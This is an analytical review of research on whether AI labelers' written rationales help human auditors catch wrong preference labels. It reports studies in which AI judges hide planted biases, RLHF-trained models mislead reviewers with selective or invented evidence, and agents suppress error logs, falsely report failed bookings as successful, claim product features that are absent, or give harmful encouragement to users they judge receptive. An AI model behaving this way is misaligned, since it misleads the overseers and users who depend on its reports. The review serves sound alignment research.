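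That 19-point figure compares people who had AI help with people who had none, so much of it may come from the labels alone. Adding rationales made screeners follow the AI's recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions, as measured against in-depth expert evaluations. By the same measure, both AI groups made better decisions than the unaided group. The researchers also saw signs that rationales led screeners to reject unconventional, high-potential entries more often.

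A 2026 version of the paper is more critical of rationales. As quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without explanations. The proposed cause is that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification", where a productive override is a person's correct rejection of a mistaken recommendation.

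The 2025 version reports that rationales added nothing to the benefit of AI advice, while the 2026 version reports that they removed it. Both describe the same 228 screeners, so the conclusion seems to depend on how the researchers measured quality. Rationales may also have had little effect on average agreement with the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, puts agreement at roughly 75% in both AI groups and 54% in the unaided one. If those numbers are right, nearly all of the average shift came from the recommendation itself, and the rationales mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection.

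### Reasons that people can check

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, is an earlier analysis of the same field experiment and suggests that rationales have the most effect on subjective judgments. It separated objective criteria, which concern facts about an entry, from subjective ones, which concern its quality or promise. Screeners followed explained and unexplained recommendations about equally often on objective criteria, but they followed the explained ones 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria. Experts were no more resistant than volunteers, which gives developers little reason to expect that hiring more qualified auditors would solve the problem.

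The working paper also used mouse tracking. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more with the recommendation, as measured by their clicks, were more likely to overrule it. This correlation was stronger when the recommendation came with a rationale. Some screeners may have doubted the recommendation first and then clicked to find grounds for rejecting it, but the correlation is also what one would expect if a factual reason gives a sceptical reader something to look up.

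Cohen and colleagues found the clearest case of rationales helping people catch errors. They gave each of 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six questions correctly and four incorrectly. The students saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of support. In the table, "recovered" means a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the correct one.

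| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved students' decisions both when its answer was correct and when it was wrong. A general rise in reliance would instead have helped on the six correct answers and hurt on the four wrong ones. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong answers, so the 20-point gain in recovery has a margin of error of at least 15 points. Recovery also understates how often students caught the AI's errors, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer but chose another wrong option counted as a failure. An auditor with only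 two options who rejects the wrong answer chooses the correct one.

Results were less favourable in a separate experiment with 100 students and RAVEN visual puzzles. Students who read the AI's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw its probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppress recovery, but the researchers have since softened this claim. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a revision of 18 August 2026 in which the differences in recovery among the four kinds of AI support are not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

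Even without that revision, the comparison would be weak evidence that rationales caused the gap. The explanations and the probabilities came from different models, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six out of ten. Some of the gap could exist because the AI's errors were easier to spot in one group than in the other. Comparing the explanations with the AI's answer alone isolates the effect of rationales, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, at 57.0% versus 53.5%.

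One likely cause of the contrast between the two tasks is how easily a reader can compare the explanation with the problem. An LSAT question is short and, like its explanation, written in words, so the reader can check a claimed inference against the sentence it depends on. With a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes and positions. *Graphionale* (2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. In its experiment, drawing the AI's rationale as a graph of linked claims helped people judge when to trust it on verbal problems but made their judgment worse on visual ones.

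The content of the explanations differed too. The researchers asked the model to explain its best choice in three or four lines for the visual puzzles, but to write a sentence or two on every option for the LSAT questions. When the AI chose wrongly on the LSAT, the student therefore still had a comment on the correct option, and might have found it more convincing than the comment on the AI's choice. Cohen and colleagues caution that the model, the task and the style of explanation all changed together, so they cannot tell from their data which of these mattered. NVIDIA's labelers discuss the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, so their rationales are closer to the LSAT explanations than to the visual ones.

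These results fit the explanation that a rationale narrows what an auditor has to check. Without one, the auditor has to search both answers for any fault that might decide the comparison. A rationale that names the passage, figure or inference on which the choice rests reduces that search to one check, and if the check fails, the auditor rejects the label. Making such steps visible helped in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), where people who could explore an AI's reasoning as an interactive graph were better at finding the exact step where it went wrong.

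Some rationales make no claim that an auditor can look up. An auditor who reads that an answer is clearer or more promising can only agree or disagree, and one who agrees may accept the rationale instead of searching for errors. The predictions in Marusich's experiment also left nothing to look up. A sentence linking few absences to a pass can be true of students in general even when the prediction for a particular student is wrong, and nothing on the screen would reveal the error.

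SNLI does not fit this account well. Both sentences in an SNLI item are short and fully visible, yet in Wang's experiment the explanations did not help people when the label was wrong. A checkable step is apparently not enough if people do not check it, or if the explanation covers only the label the AI chose.

Preference labels mix both situations, sometimes within one comparison. Rationales can expose what a labeler got wrong, but they help much less with what it failed to consider. For example, two honest labelers might make the same mistake about the library report in different ways. One misreads the document and writes that Summary B correctly gives the opening date as 14 May. An auditor can catch that error in a minute by looking up the date cited in the rationale. The other labeler never compares the dates and praises only B's clarity, so the auditor has to find the error without help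 from the rationale.

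## Rationales written to defend a wrong answer

A compromised labeler can defend a wrong label without writing anything false, unlike the honest labeler that misread the date. The worse of two answers usually has some real merit, which the labeler can cite as its reason. How much auditors can learn from a rationale therefore depends partly on how much the label restricts what a model can write to defend it.

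### How tightly a label limits its rationale

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to choose between two answers and give reasons. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised one answer as vague and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the experimenter said the model had chosen it.

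The models may have objected largely because they could still see their first set of reasons in the conversation. When Wu had them begin by choosing without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time. In another condition, the experimenter reported the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, and the median model did so in 91.4% of cases. A model that corrects a mistaken report of its choice may still readily change that choice under pressure.

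Models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found that some wrong answers were hard to defend. They were writing explanations for wrong answers to SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. When one sentence did follow from the other, they found it almost impossible, for people or for models, to argue logically that the two contradicted each other, so they defended "neutral", the option in between, instead. Wrong labels seem easy to defend when the comparison is close and much harder when the label is absurd.

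The close comparisons may also matter most in training. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained two reward models on the result. Flipping the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The wrong labels that are easiest to defend could therefore be the most damaging, although 30% is a very large share to flip and neither reward model had more than about two billion parameters.

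Wu tried a similar trick on people, and they did worse than most of the models. Fifty participants chose between AI answers and then justified their choices, but on 200 occasions the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps. Their justifications for the swapped answers matched the genuine ones in length and writing time. A developer who asks auditors to explain each verdict should not treat the explanation as proof that the auditor compared the two answers carefully.

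### What rationales leave out

A rationale can be true but unfaithful, meaning that it omits what actually produced the label. Summary B in the library example is clearer than Summary A, but if the labeler chose it because it came second on the screen, a rationale about clarity leaves out the cause. Nobody can observe that cause directly in ordinary use, so researchers usually create one by adding a cue that should not matter. They check whether the model's answer changes, and then whether its reasons mention the cue.

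*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how cues affected six AI judges that compared pairs of answers and gave a short reason for each choice. One cue dated each answer to either 1950 or 2025. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points towards the answer dated 2025, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B cited the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions. On creative writing, they cited the dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons respectively, though their choices still shifted by about 30 points.

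The judges' reasons almost never mentioned cues about who had written an answer. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that audits based on rationales would miss much of this kind of bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also reports that choices moved with planted cues that the justifications never mentioned. The test used only 100 pairs from each dataset. It also asked judges for a concise reason, which leaves little room for minor influences, but a shift of 71 points is not minor.

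Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and ran twelve open-weight reasoning models on them. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, Young cites rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 from Chen and colleagues (2025). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young's percentages are approximate, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

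Models also give unfaithful rationales when no cue has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified systematically biased answers to ordinary questions without disclosing the bias. Models that think before answering did this less, but still did it.

Some researchers think the hint tests exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have skipped, and the model might then accurately report its reasons for choosing that option. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning dishonest, but an auditor reading it still wouldn't learn that the hint changed the answer.

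None of the models in these tests were told to hide anything, so a labeler could mislead auditors without intending to. If tampered training data had taught it to favour one company's products, it could well justify its choices by citing clarity and detail, much as these judges did when a date had influenced theirs.

### Defending the second-best answer

Ajwani and colleagues tested whether explanations make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. For each of 500 common-sense questions, they picked a wrong option that was only slightly worse than the right one and had three commercial models write explanations defending it. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong option was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

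| Model that wrote the explanation | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three rises are statistically significant by the paper's tests, but only GPT-4's is large, and it is hard to interpret. The "before" ratings concern the same questions and wrong options in all three rows, so they should be about equal, but they differ by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the rises. The rating after reading GPT-4's explanations was also the lowest of the three. GPT-4's raters may have started out stricter. The study also had no group that saw the wrong answer endorsed without an explanation.

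The crowdworkers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness and 4.85 for fluency, even though every explanation defended a wrong answer. Either the explanations contained few false statements or the crowdworkers missed them. In both cases, an auditor who rejects a label only after finding an error in its rationale could accept wrong labels.

### What a deceptive explanation adds to a wrong label

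*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 589 participants. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing feedback from an AI system. A label-only group saw just the verdict that the headline was true or false, while the other participants also read an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, meaning that it labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

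The experiment produced 11,780 ratings. The averages below follow from the paper's regression.

| Headline | Honest label | Honest label and explanation | Deceptive label | Deceptive label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The deceptive label did most of the damage. Compared with an honest label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding the explanation moved both ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. (The paper quotes 0.32 and 0.72 for the added effect, but these are interaction terms, which also reflect how explanations worked alongside honest labels.)

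A quarter of a point is small on a five-point scale, but it changed which headlines people rated higher. People who saw only deceptive labels still rated true headlines slightly above false ones on average, while those who also read deceptive explanations rated the false ones higher. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations left accuracy about the same, but those explanations supported the model's actual predictions. Marusich and colleagues list deliberately misleading explanations as a question they had not explored.

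When another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, explanations added essentially nothing to the deceptive label's effect for false statements, and their added effect for true ones was not significant. The label alone had a stronger influence than it did on headlines, moving ratings by about 1.2 points for false statements and 1.4 for true ones. Perhaps people who don't know a piece of trivia know little that would contradict the label, so an explanation adds less. The paper's abstract mentions only the headlines, so a reader could easily miss the trivia results.

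Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 more on false ones. Part of this gap probably arises because honest feedback pushes people towards what they already lean towards believing, while deceptive feedback pushes them away from it and has more room to move them. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations. For an audit, it is more informative to compare a deceptive label with and without its explanation.

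### Whether the reasons support the label

Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by logical validity. They call an explanation valid if its being true would guarantee that the label is right. Among deceptive explanations for false headlines, the invalid ones produced ratings 0.35 points lower than the valid ones, and the researchers found no sign that the invalid ones misled people. On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Apparently an invalid explanation can still make people doubt a true headline, even if it can't make them believe a false one.

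This distinction is useful because any valid argument for a wrong label must contain at least one false statement. A rationale for a wrong label therefore has either a gap in its logic or a false statement, and an auditor can look for both. The library rationale has a gap in its logic, because Summary B could be clearer, be better organised and put the main news first, and still lose under instructions that rank accuracy above style. An auditor can see this from the instructions and the rationale, without opening the report.

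When a rationale leaves out a criterion such as accuracy, the auditor can check that criterion next. The omission doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because an honest labeler might not mention accuracy if the two summaries being compared are equally accurate. This method fails if the rubric itself has been altered, because the rationale would then follow correctly from the wrong criteria.

Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more inclined to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one possible reason. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this result does not show how real experts would do.

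### Trust in right and wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, in random order, with an answer and an explanation from an AI model. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. For each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on, such as the explanation or their own confidence in the answer.

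People credited the explanation on about 65% of trials, whether the answer was right or wrong. On those trials, mean trust did not differ significantly between correct answers (4.59) and wrong ones (4.53). People who relied on what they already knew distinguished correct answers from wrong ones much better.

| Trials | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant credited the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
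| Participant credited prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

People resisted the misleading explanations on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. The same happened on questions about medicine and business. Fan and colleagues think people defer to the explanation when an answer is hard to verify. Their survey also made verification harder than it would be in most audits, because it discouraged participants from looking up facts by warning those who left the page and excluding those who left more than five times.

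The prior-knowledge result does not necessarily conflict with Danry's finding that people who felt knowledgeable were no safer, because the two studies measured different things. Danry and colleagues asked people how well they knew the topic, while Fan and colleagues isolated the trials on which people said they were confident about that particular answer. A doctor's general knowledge of medicine helps an auditor with a wrong label only if it covers the claim in dispute.

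### How far the near-equality holds

The study's striking figures, 4.59 and 4.53, come only from trials selected by participants' own reports of whether they had relied on prior knowledge. People who recognise a wrong answer will often credit prior knowledge, which excludes that trial, so the remaining trials are largely those where people had no other way to tell that an answer was wrong. Across all trials, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so participants did notice something. That gap is modest on a seven-point scale, and it averages over fields where wrong answers were trusted less and fields where they were trusted more.

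The near-equality is still informative about explanations. People could also credit the explanation when they found it unconvincing, so these trials include cases where reading it lowered their trust. If the explanations for wrong answers had been noticeably worse, the average should have dropped, but it hardly did.

The study cannot show that the explanations caused the trust, because every answer came with one. Danry's results suggest that people would also have put a good deal of trust in a wrong answer without an explanation. Participants came from a university and a crowdsourcing site, and none was auditing with written criteria and a source document. They rated their trust but did not have to accept or reject anything. A rating of 4.5 is close to the middle of the scale, and an auditor with that much trust in a label might check it.

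The proportion of wrong answers, three in four, was also unusually high, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than auditors who see one bad label in a hundred. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 during the survey. An auditor who has just approved fifty sound labels in a row would probably be less suspicious, since trust in this study rose after a run of correct answers.

Comparisons on which auditors cannot tell right labels from wrong ones add only noise to a spot-check. Suppose half of all comparisons are hard, and 1% of labels are corrupted, spread evenly over easy and hard comparisons. Auditors reject 10% of sound labels on both kinds, but they catch 60% of wrong labels on easy comparisons and only 10% on hard ones. The overall catch rate is then 35%, and the audit needs about 129,600 labels by the formula for spot-checks. Auditing only the easy comparisons would require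 about 32,400. If the labeler gives wrong labels mainly on hard comparisons, however, this saving disappears and an audit of easy ones would give false reassurance.

### Whether bad rationales leave traces

If wrong labels tended to come with a recognisable kind of rationale, a program could help find them by scanning every rationale in a dataset, which no team of auditors can do. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training simple text classifiers to predict, from the wording of the rationale alone, whether a label was correct. It used 30,300 labels that four AI models had given to teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, such as asking a student to justify an answer. Human experts had already labeled the same remarks.

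The best classifier was right 81.1% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). Its F1 was above 0.85 on rationales written by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 on those written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedging and were usually longer, while those for correct labels more often tied the label to evidence with words such as "because". Wrong rationales were about as complex as correct ones, so complexity was of little use in telling them apart.

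Scores also varied with the type of label. Classifiers trained separately for each type scored 0.86 on requests for accuracy, which have fairly concrete signs, but only 0.48 on requests for reasoning, where the label depends more on interpretation. Many preference labels probably depend on interpretation too.

Wrong labels would also be much rarer in an audit than in the test, where the published scores imply that roughly half the labels were wrong. If only 1% of 100,000 labels were wrong and the classifier performed equally well, it would flag 15,000 to 25,000 labels, of which only about one in 20 to 30 would be wrong. The ranges reflect some ambiguity in the paper about whether recall refers to correct or incorrect labels. Reviewing the flagged labels would still find errors at several times the rate of reviewing labels chosen at random.

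The total number of flags would be even more useful than the individual flags. In this example, corruption would add about 615 flags, while chance variation would be about 110 to 135. A spot-check of 2,000 labels would be far less sensitive. The developer would need to know the classifier's normal flagging rate precisely, because corruption would raise it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

All of this assumes that deliberate errors look like honest ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedging as uncertainty that the models put into words. A labeler that makes an honest mistake is often unsure of its answer, but one with misaligned aims might know which answer is better, and one with a tampered rubric or a backdoor might apply its wrong rule with full confidence. In either case, there would be little uncertainty for the rationale to reveal.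 The developer would also have no examples of the compromised labeler's errors to train the classifier on.

Danry's materials provide a little evidence on deliberate errors. The researchers found no significant differences between their honest and deceptive explanations for headlines in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. They had only 56 explanations, and a classifier based on individual words might find something these four measures missed. But the comparison gives no reason to expect that deceptive rationales will stand out by their style.

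The lower score for Claude 4.5 Sonnet points to another difficulty. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that as models write more fluently, their rationales for wrong labels look more like their rationales for correct ones. This is a guess based on only four models, but a developer still should not assume that a detector built for one labeler will work on its successor.

A model's reasoning before its final answer may show the influence of a hint better than its rationale does. In Young's tests, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text. An auditor who sees only the rationale would miss most of these. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though it may be partly because answers are shorter.

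Even a labeler's thinking text could fail to reveal errors that come from its training. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

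## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead

A labeler trained on human approval could learn to write rationales that persuade auditors to accept wrong labels, even if nobody tampered with it. Most researchers agree that this incentive exists, but they disagree about how often ordinary training produces the behaviour. The best-known experiment on the behaviour has drawn a detailed critique.

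### How approval can rise while correctness stays the same

Suppose people review a model's answers, and training rewards the model for each approval. Let a be the share of answers that are right, r the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and reviewers approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 70%. Training could raise that rate to 80% by making the model right 80% of the time, or by leaving its accuracy at 60% and making its wrong answers convincing enough that reviewers approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to reach. On hard tasks, that may well be making wrong answers more convincing.

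More convincing wrong answers also weaken the incentive to be right. Each extra percentage point of right answers adds r − w points of approval, which is half a point at the start but only a quarter of a point once reviewers approve 65% of wrong answers. If reviewers cannot tell right from wrong, more right answers add no approval. The experiment by Fan and colleagues came close to this on hard questions, where people trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones.

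Training on real users' reactions has produced mild versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In the most aggressive version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which reports on another production chatbot, found that a reward based on thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and flattery near the end of a chat. Its developers kept such signals out of direct reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Ending a conversation early doesn't mislead anyone, but in both cases the signal rewarded something other than a better answer. *How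 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the problem more generally and gives conditions under which preference data leads to a biased reward, and then to a model that agrees with its users too readily.

### Reviewers who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what approval training does when the reviewer cannot see everything that happened. Their reviewer infers from the available evidence what probably happened, and prefers whichever outcome looks better under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the reviewer had seen everything. If data is unlimited and what happened fully determines the evidence, it therefore trains the model to maximise the value the reviewer perceives instead of the true value.

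Let A be the average apparent value of a model's behaviour and V its average true value. Let O be the average amount by which the reviewer overestimates outcomes, and U the average amount by which the reviewer underestimates them. Every gap between appearance and truth is one or the other, so

A − V = O − U

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the reviewer overestimates the model more (O is higher), and the model looks better as a result (A is higher).
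- **Overjustification:** the reviewer underestimates the model less (U is lower), but the model does less real good (V is lower).

Their main theorem is that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour, it must involve at least one of these failures. The best-looking behaviour has a higher A and a lower V, so A − V is larger. O − U must therefore be larger too, which means that O is higher or U is lower. The result also covers DPO. The definitions do not require the model to intend a false belief.

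In the paper's first example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages in the log, which is all the reviewer sees. A reviewer who seldom suspects that a clean log hides a failure will reward the agent for suppressing errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. In the second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A reviewer who distrusts an empty log teaches the agent to produce long logs that the reviewer would rather not read, which is called overjustification. Telling auditors to be more suspicious could therefore have a drawback, since a labeler trained on their verdicts might learn to write long rationales that use up the time they need for checking.

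An auditor who never opens the library's annual report is a reviewer of this kind. The auditor's verdict is the same whether Summary B has the right date or the wrong one, so a labeler can't learn from any number of these verdicts that the date matters. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that even a training method given the reviewer's exact beliefs cannot always recover what the reviewer values. In four small simulations, a method given those beliefs found the truly best behaviour in three and standard RLHF found it in none, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

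The theory describes an ideal endpoint of training, so it does not predict how far a real model would move toward it. It also excludes cases in which the model itself tells the reviewer what happened, as a labeler does in a rationale, so it may understate the problem for labelers.

### An experiment with reviewers short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF and asked the reviewers to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, and the reviewer had three minutes with the passage, the question and the argument. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems.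 The reviewer had ten minutes and could run tests on the model's program.

The rewards came from three sources. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and another on the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote only a few simple tests.

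| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's abstract lists the rises in wrong outputs accepted as "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These are percentage points, and both relative rises are about 60%. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair but leaves few cases, about 100 per setting judging by their sampling plan. Each rise therefore has a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

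Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments, and the researchers had dropped applicants who agreed blindly with the model during practice. On programming, reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and still made more mistakes. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong more often than right when choosing between two options.

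Reviewers' comments suggest that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked better, although the model had invented some of it and picked the rest selectively from the passage.

If the reviews are treated as a spot-check, the task-specific result means that the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. These rates are close to the two in the earlier sample-size examples, where the lower rate quadrupled the number of labels that auditors had to check. The comparison is rough because these reviewers judged single answers, not preference labels.

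### The dispute over how the models were trained

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice and the misleading outputs as its unintended result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. The program cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the model read it. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, they found that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

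The reward model received the question, the two options and the trained model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check the argument against the text. A model trained this way could seldom work out the right answer and earned little extra reward for giving it, so training had little to improve except the argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

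They then reran the general-reward setting with the full story available to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose with the reward and reached about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues took the full stories away again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole cause of the original pattern, and they did not test whether the newer model or the new prompts made the difference. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, which would exclude the pattern Wen and colleagues reported, where approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

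The critique's two larger limits are that it reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The corrected model was still wrong on about 30% of questions, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. A model could become more accurate while its remaining errors become more persuasive. In programming, the original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have rewarded dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming models, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

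The original authors replied that they deliberately used a weak reward model to represent reviewers who have no time to check a long source. They noted that earlier research had also used judges who could not read the story, though Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater. The original authors added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

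The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Many real reviewers approve work without opening the source, and a reward model that cannot see the source roughly imitates them. Shortening the stories that the model itself has to read doesn't resemble anything reviewers do, and a developer who noticed it would fix it.

Most of the disagreement is about how the models were trained. The critique does not undermine the finding that people accepted these models' wrong outputs more often, even with the passage in front of them and money at stake. But it removes most of the support the QuALITY experiments gave to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. One successful rerun is too little to show that ordinary RLHF is safe, and Chandna and colleagues do not say it is. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead,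 and note that it has already caused problems in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

### Approval training when the model has the facts

Other experiments avoid the problem with the shortened stories by giving the model facts that the evaluator could not see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could read a table of product features hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell.

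Liang and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant on feedback that simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. They then tested both assistants on 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. True utility ran from −1 to 1 and was negative if the product failed the buyer's requirement.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Buyers' regret rate |
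|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served its customers better.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's claims about product features with the information the model could read. When a product lacked a desirable feature, the model claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before approval training and 67.9% after. When the feature was not specified, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, and had not become confused about them to the same degree.

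The training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to leave a false impression. The library rationale is an example, whatever produced it. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in buyers' utility before training and 0.89 after, when it was the most harmful of the study's four kinds of misleading language. The figures for paltering are less reliable than those for plain false claims, because an AI judge identified the misleading language and people agreed only weakly with one another about it.

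Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique.) In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the tool failed, which the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while treating the others properly.

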